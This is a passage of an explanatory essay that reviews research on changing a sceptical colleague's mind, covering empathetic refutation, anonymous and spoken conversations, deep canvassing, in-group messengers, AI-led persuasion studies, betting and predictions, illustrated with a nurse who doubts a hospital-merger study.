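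These interviews may have had so little effect because the model gave no new information. The nurse has probably already heard every argument she can recall herself, but she may not know how the small hospitals in the study fared. A six-turn exchange with a computer program is also a poor substitute for a skilled interviewer.

Doctors who talk to patients about vaccines have tried combining questions with facts. *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training* describes an approach in which the doctor asks about the patient's concerns, listens, affirms the patient, and corrects any misconceptions. The approach is based on the idea that an objection often grows from an "attitude root", such as fear or distrust, which the doctor should address along with the objection.

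This method comes closest, of those discussed here, to diagnosing a motive and choosing a reply to suit it. But attitude roots differ from the motives in the nurse's case. The trials compared doctors who had learned the method with doctors who hadn't, and nobody tested whether a reply works better when it is aimed at the right root rather than the wrong one.

Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025), in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, assigned 30 Romanian family doctors to learn this combined method, learn motivational interviewing, or receive no training. The doctors then talked to 334 hesitant patients about vaccines against influenza and HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Attitudes to vaccines improved more among patients whose doctors had learned the combined method. But with only 30 doctors, a few who were unusually good or bad at talking to patients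 could have affected the result.

*Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* reports a trial with American parents who were hesitant about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. It found that parents were more willing to vaccinate after reading a briefing and then talking to an AI interviewer. The trial measured parents' intentions, not whether their children received the vaccine.

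The colleague could follow the same order. He could first ask the nurse what worries her about a merger and which finding in the study she doubts most, then show her the part about that finding.

### Talking without an audience

If the nurse is protecting her place among the campaigners, she will probably be more open when none of them can find out what she says. Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023, *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*) offered randomly chosen Americans money to discuss a contentious issue anonymously with a supporter of the other party through an app. They report that 1,201 people downloaded the app. Those who had these conversations became less polarized than people who wrote an essay on the same question.

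In 2025 Lacko and Prošek re-analysed the experiment's data and reproduced the calculations, but when they applied a different statistical method, only two of the results that Combs and colleagues had reported were more likely than no effect. The experiment also didn't compare anonymous conversations with the same conversations under real names, so the chat may have helped just because each person met a civil opponent.

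Conversations across party lines seem to help less when people argue. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that online chats brought supporters of different British parties closer, but less so when the partners disagreed. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* describes American experiments in which people felt warmer towards the other party after a video call with one of its supporters about an uncontroversial subject, though the feeling had faded by a later follow-up.

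So one friendly lunch with the nurse might improve relations without changing her view of the study, and the improvement may not last.

Talking over lunch is still a better choice than emailing. In *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement*, Bevis, Schroeder and Yeomans (2026) paired people who disagreed on subjects such as legalising drugs and had them either speak or write to each other. In pooled results from three of the experiments, people who spoke felt they understood each other better than those who wrote, by 0.38 standard deviations, and felt less conflict, by 0.16. Speaking also brought their opinions closer together. Yet 84% of people said they would rather write when they expected a disagreement. An email also leaves a record that the nurse's friends might read, though the experiments did not test the effect of this.

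### Deep canvassing

The longest-lasting effects come from deep canvassing, a door-to-door method in which the canvasser listens without judging and the two people exchange stories from their own lives. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that short conversations like this in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for months. In 2020 they reported experiments on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, in which some canvassers only gave arguments and others also exchanged stories. Arguments alone had no effect, but adding stories produced a small change that again lasted for months.

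This doesn't show that privacy helps. People at their own front doors usually have no fellow party members watching, but nobody compared private doorstep conversations with public ones, and a voter may have relaxed because the canvasser didn't contradict her. The researchers who ran the experiment with the 729 writers also point out that we don't know exactly what the canvassers said or avoided saying, or whether people without such training could do the same.

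The experiments also concerned feelings about a group of people, whereas the nurse disputes a fact. If the colleague told her about a relative who was treated well at a merged hospital, she might find the idea of a merger less threatening. But one patient's story is much weaker evidence about patient safety than the study, so he should use it only to start the conversation.

If several of her friends in the campaign have told him they accept the study and don't mind him saying so, telling her may help more than another argument. Similarly, Saudi husbands became more willing to sign their wives up for a job service once they knew their neighbours' views.

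### Speakers from her own side

Someone defending the campaign itself will probably be less suspicious of criticism from inside it. Most of the evidence for this in ordinary arguments comes from the experiments on insults and criticism, which found small effects. Researchers have since tested the idea on a decision that matters.

In an experiment reported in 2023, Bradley Larsen and colleagues showed an online advertisement for COVID-19 vaccines in randomly chosen US counties. The advertisement used a Fox News report of Donald Trump recommending the vaccine. More people then got vaccinated in those counties than in the others. This is unusually strong evidence because it concerns what people did rather than what they told a researcher.

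The study doesn't show why the advertisement worked. Some of Trump's supporters may have stopped feeling that vaccination was a concession to the other side, as the group-defence account would predict. Others may just trust his judgement on most things, including vaccines. The researchers also didn't test the same message with a speaker from the other party, so we can't tell how much the effect depended on the speaker.

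Outsiders' arguments can still influence people, so the nurse's colleague need not stay silent and find a campaigner to speak for him. In a 2023 study, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand gave American partisans arguments about a range of policies, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader's position influenced people, but the arguments shifted their views about as much whether or not they knew that position.

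If this holds outside surveys, a sound argument and a speaker loyal to the group each help, independently of the other. The colleague can explain the study himself and hope that a respected campaigner later says the same.

Appealing to a different loyalty may also help. Zeng (2021), in *A Relational Identity-Based Solution to Group Polarization*, asked some American parents to write about parenthood before they read basic facts about COVID-19. Democrats and Republicans then disagreed less about how dangerous the disease was and which precautions to support. The experiment had only 237 participants, and many small experiments of this kind do not replicate.

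Still, the nurse has been in her profession longer than in the campaign. The colleague could reasonably ask her what she would say about the study if it concerned a hospital in another town. The colleague could also link the study to a plan the campaigners like, such as better transport to the larger hospital, although the geoengineering study gave this tactic only modest support.

### Arguing with a machine

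An AI model can't gloat, and it isn't part of the campaign or one of the managers. Conversations with AI models are therefore a useful test of whether evidence persuades people when no human rival is present.

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known test in 2024. People who believed a conspiracy theory described it in their own words, along with the evidence that had convinced them. They then discussed it with an AI model instructed to change their minds. On average, their belief fell considerably, and it was still below its original level when the researchers asked again later. This was surprising because many psychologists thought such beliefs met psychological needs and so wouldn't respond to facts.

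Later experiments suggest that the facts mattered more than the absence of a human rival. Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that these conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. Costello and his co-authors found that the effect depended on the model giving facts and evidence. A model can also answer the particular evidence a person has in mind, which a leaflet can't. Tailoring made no clear difference in the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, but there the model knew people's backgrounds and not their reasons.

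However, a conspiracy theory isn't always a group position, and people may become more defensive if they think the AI is biased towards one side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans. Each believed at least one of six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to persuade them otherwise in a short conversation.

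Some people first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party. A stronger version also mentioned the possible political leanings of Sam Altman, who runs the company behind ChatGPT, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the claim fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, which is a 28% smaller effect than with no warning. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the claim altogether, compared with 22.1% after the stronger warning.

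People who had read the stronger warning also wrote and argued more, though they were no more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits motivated reasoning best. But if the warning had stirred up party loyalty, it should have affected strong partisans most, and it did not. Hearing that an adviser is biased is also an honest reason to question the advice more closely.

The figures probably overstate how persuasive ChatGPT was. The researchers chose people because they agreed with a mistaken claim, and some would have agreed less when asked again even without a conversation. The study had no group without a conversation to show how many. If 0.30 points of the fall would have happened anyway, the conversation itself would have lowered agreement by 0.90 points without a warning and 0.56 with the stronger one, so the warning would have removed 38% of the effect.

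Even so, well over half of the effect would have remained. People seem to discount a partisan source, but they don't ignore it. The researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation, so how long the changes lasted is unknown.

The nurse could discuss her doubts about the merger study with an AI model at home, where she has no one to impress. She would have to check its answers, because models can promote false beliefs as well as correct them. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite research in which models spread conspiracy beliefs. She would also have to want to ask, whereas the participants in these experiments were paid to take part.

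### Answering for the listeners

None of this will change the mind of someone who already accepts the study. If the nurse accepts it but calls it worthless at a public meeting, the people worth persuading are the others in the room.

In experiments published by Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch in 2019, people followed a discussion in which somebody denied the scientific evidence on a subject such as vaccination. The denial did the most damage when nobody answered it. Giving the correct facts reduced the damage, and so did explaining the misleading technique the speaker had used, such as demanding that a vaccine be completely safe. Doing both was no better than doing either alone, and a reply did not always undo all the harm.

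Neither reply makes a claim about what the speaker believes. At the meeting, the colleague could say that the study included hospitals as small as theirs, if it did, and give the result for those hospitals. He could also point out that no study will match their hospital exactly, so the objection would rule out all evidence. If he wrongly suspects the nurse of lying, neither reply will have insulted her.

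He may learn more if he talks to the nurse alone. In another Slate Star Codex essay, Scott Alexander argues that much public argument is performed for spectators, to raise the social cost of holding an opinion. Alexander thinks people who talk in private almost always avoid this. That is too strong, since people also shout at each other in private, but the nurse has less reason to perform without an audience.

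### Asking for a prediction or a bet

The colleague could also ask the nurse to commit to something they can check. Alexander describes the double crux, a technique in which two people look for a single smaller question whose answer could change either one's mind. The nurse might say she would accept the study if the smallest hospitals in it had also improved after merging, and the colleague might say he would drop it if they had not. They could then look up the answer and leave everything else aside.

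Someone arguing for show has good reason to avoid naming such a question. But as Alexander admits, an honest person may be unable to name one, because their opinion rests on many small considerations.

A bet would test her confidence better. Suppose she says she is 90% sure that patients in a neighbouring town will do worse after its hospital merges. A bet that pays her £10 if she is right and costs her £30 if she is wrong should look attractive, since she would expect to gain £6 on average. If she thinks the chance is only 60%, she would expect to lose £6. Refusing the bet would suggest that she is less sure than she says.

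Refusing the bet would only be a hint, because plenty of people dislike gambling, can't spare £30 or think it is in bad taste to bet on patients' health. The best evidence that bets reveal private beliefs comes from Graham and Yair's surveys, where a prize led some Republicans to drop their prediction that Trump would stay in office, but they were betting anonymously. Betting against a colleague also gives each side something new to lose, so it could make a proud person defend their position harder.

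People who have to go on working together are probably better off writing down their predictions than betting money on them. Each could note what they expect the neighbouring town's figures to show in a year, and how sure they are. No trial seems to have tested whether this changes minds in a discussion, but it does stop either person from reinterpreting the result later.

### When to stop

Sometimes the colleague should give up. If he answers the nurse's objection, and she raises another and then returns to the first as if he had never answered it, she may be insincere or just unwilling to think about the study any more. Either way, he gains little by continuing unless other people are listening.

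The colleague loses less by stopping than it seems. If she is sincere, the study may still help change her mind later, when more evidence has built up against her view. Alexander suggests, as pure conjecture, that each good example slightly weakens a general conviction even when the person rejects the example. The colleague can tell her that he still thinks the study is sound, leave her a copy, and ask her to tell him if she finds a flaw.
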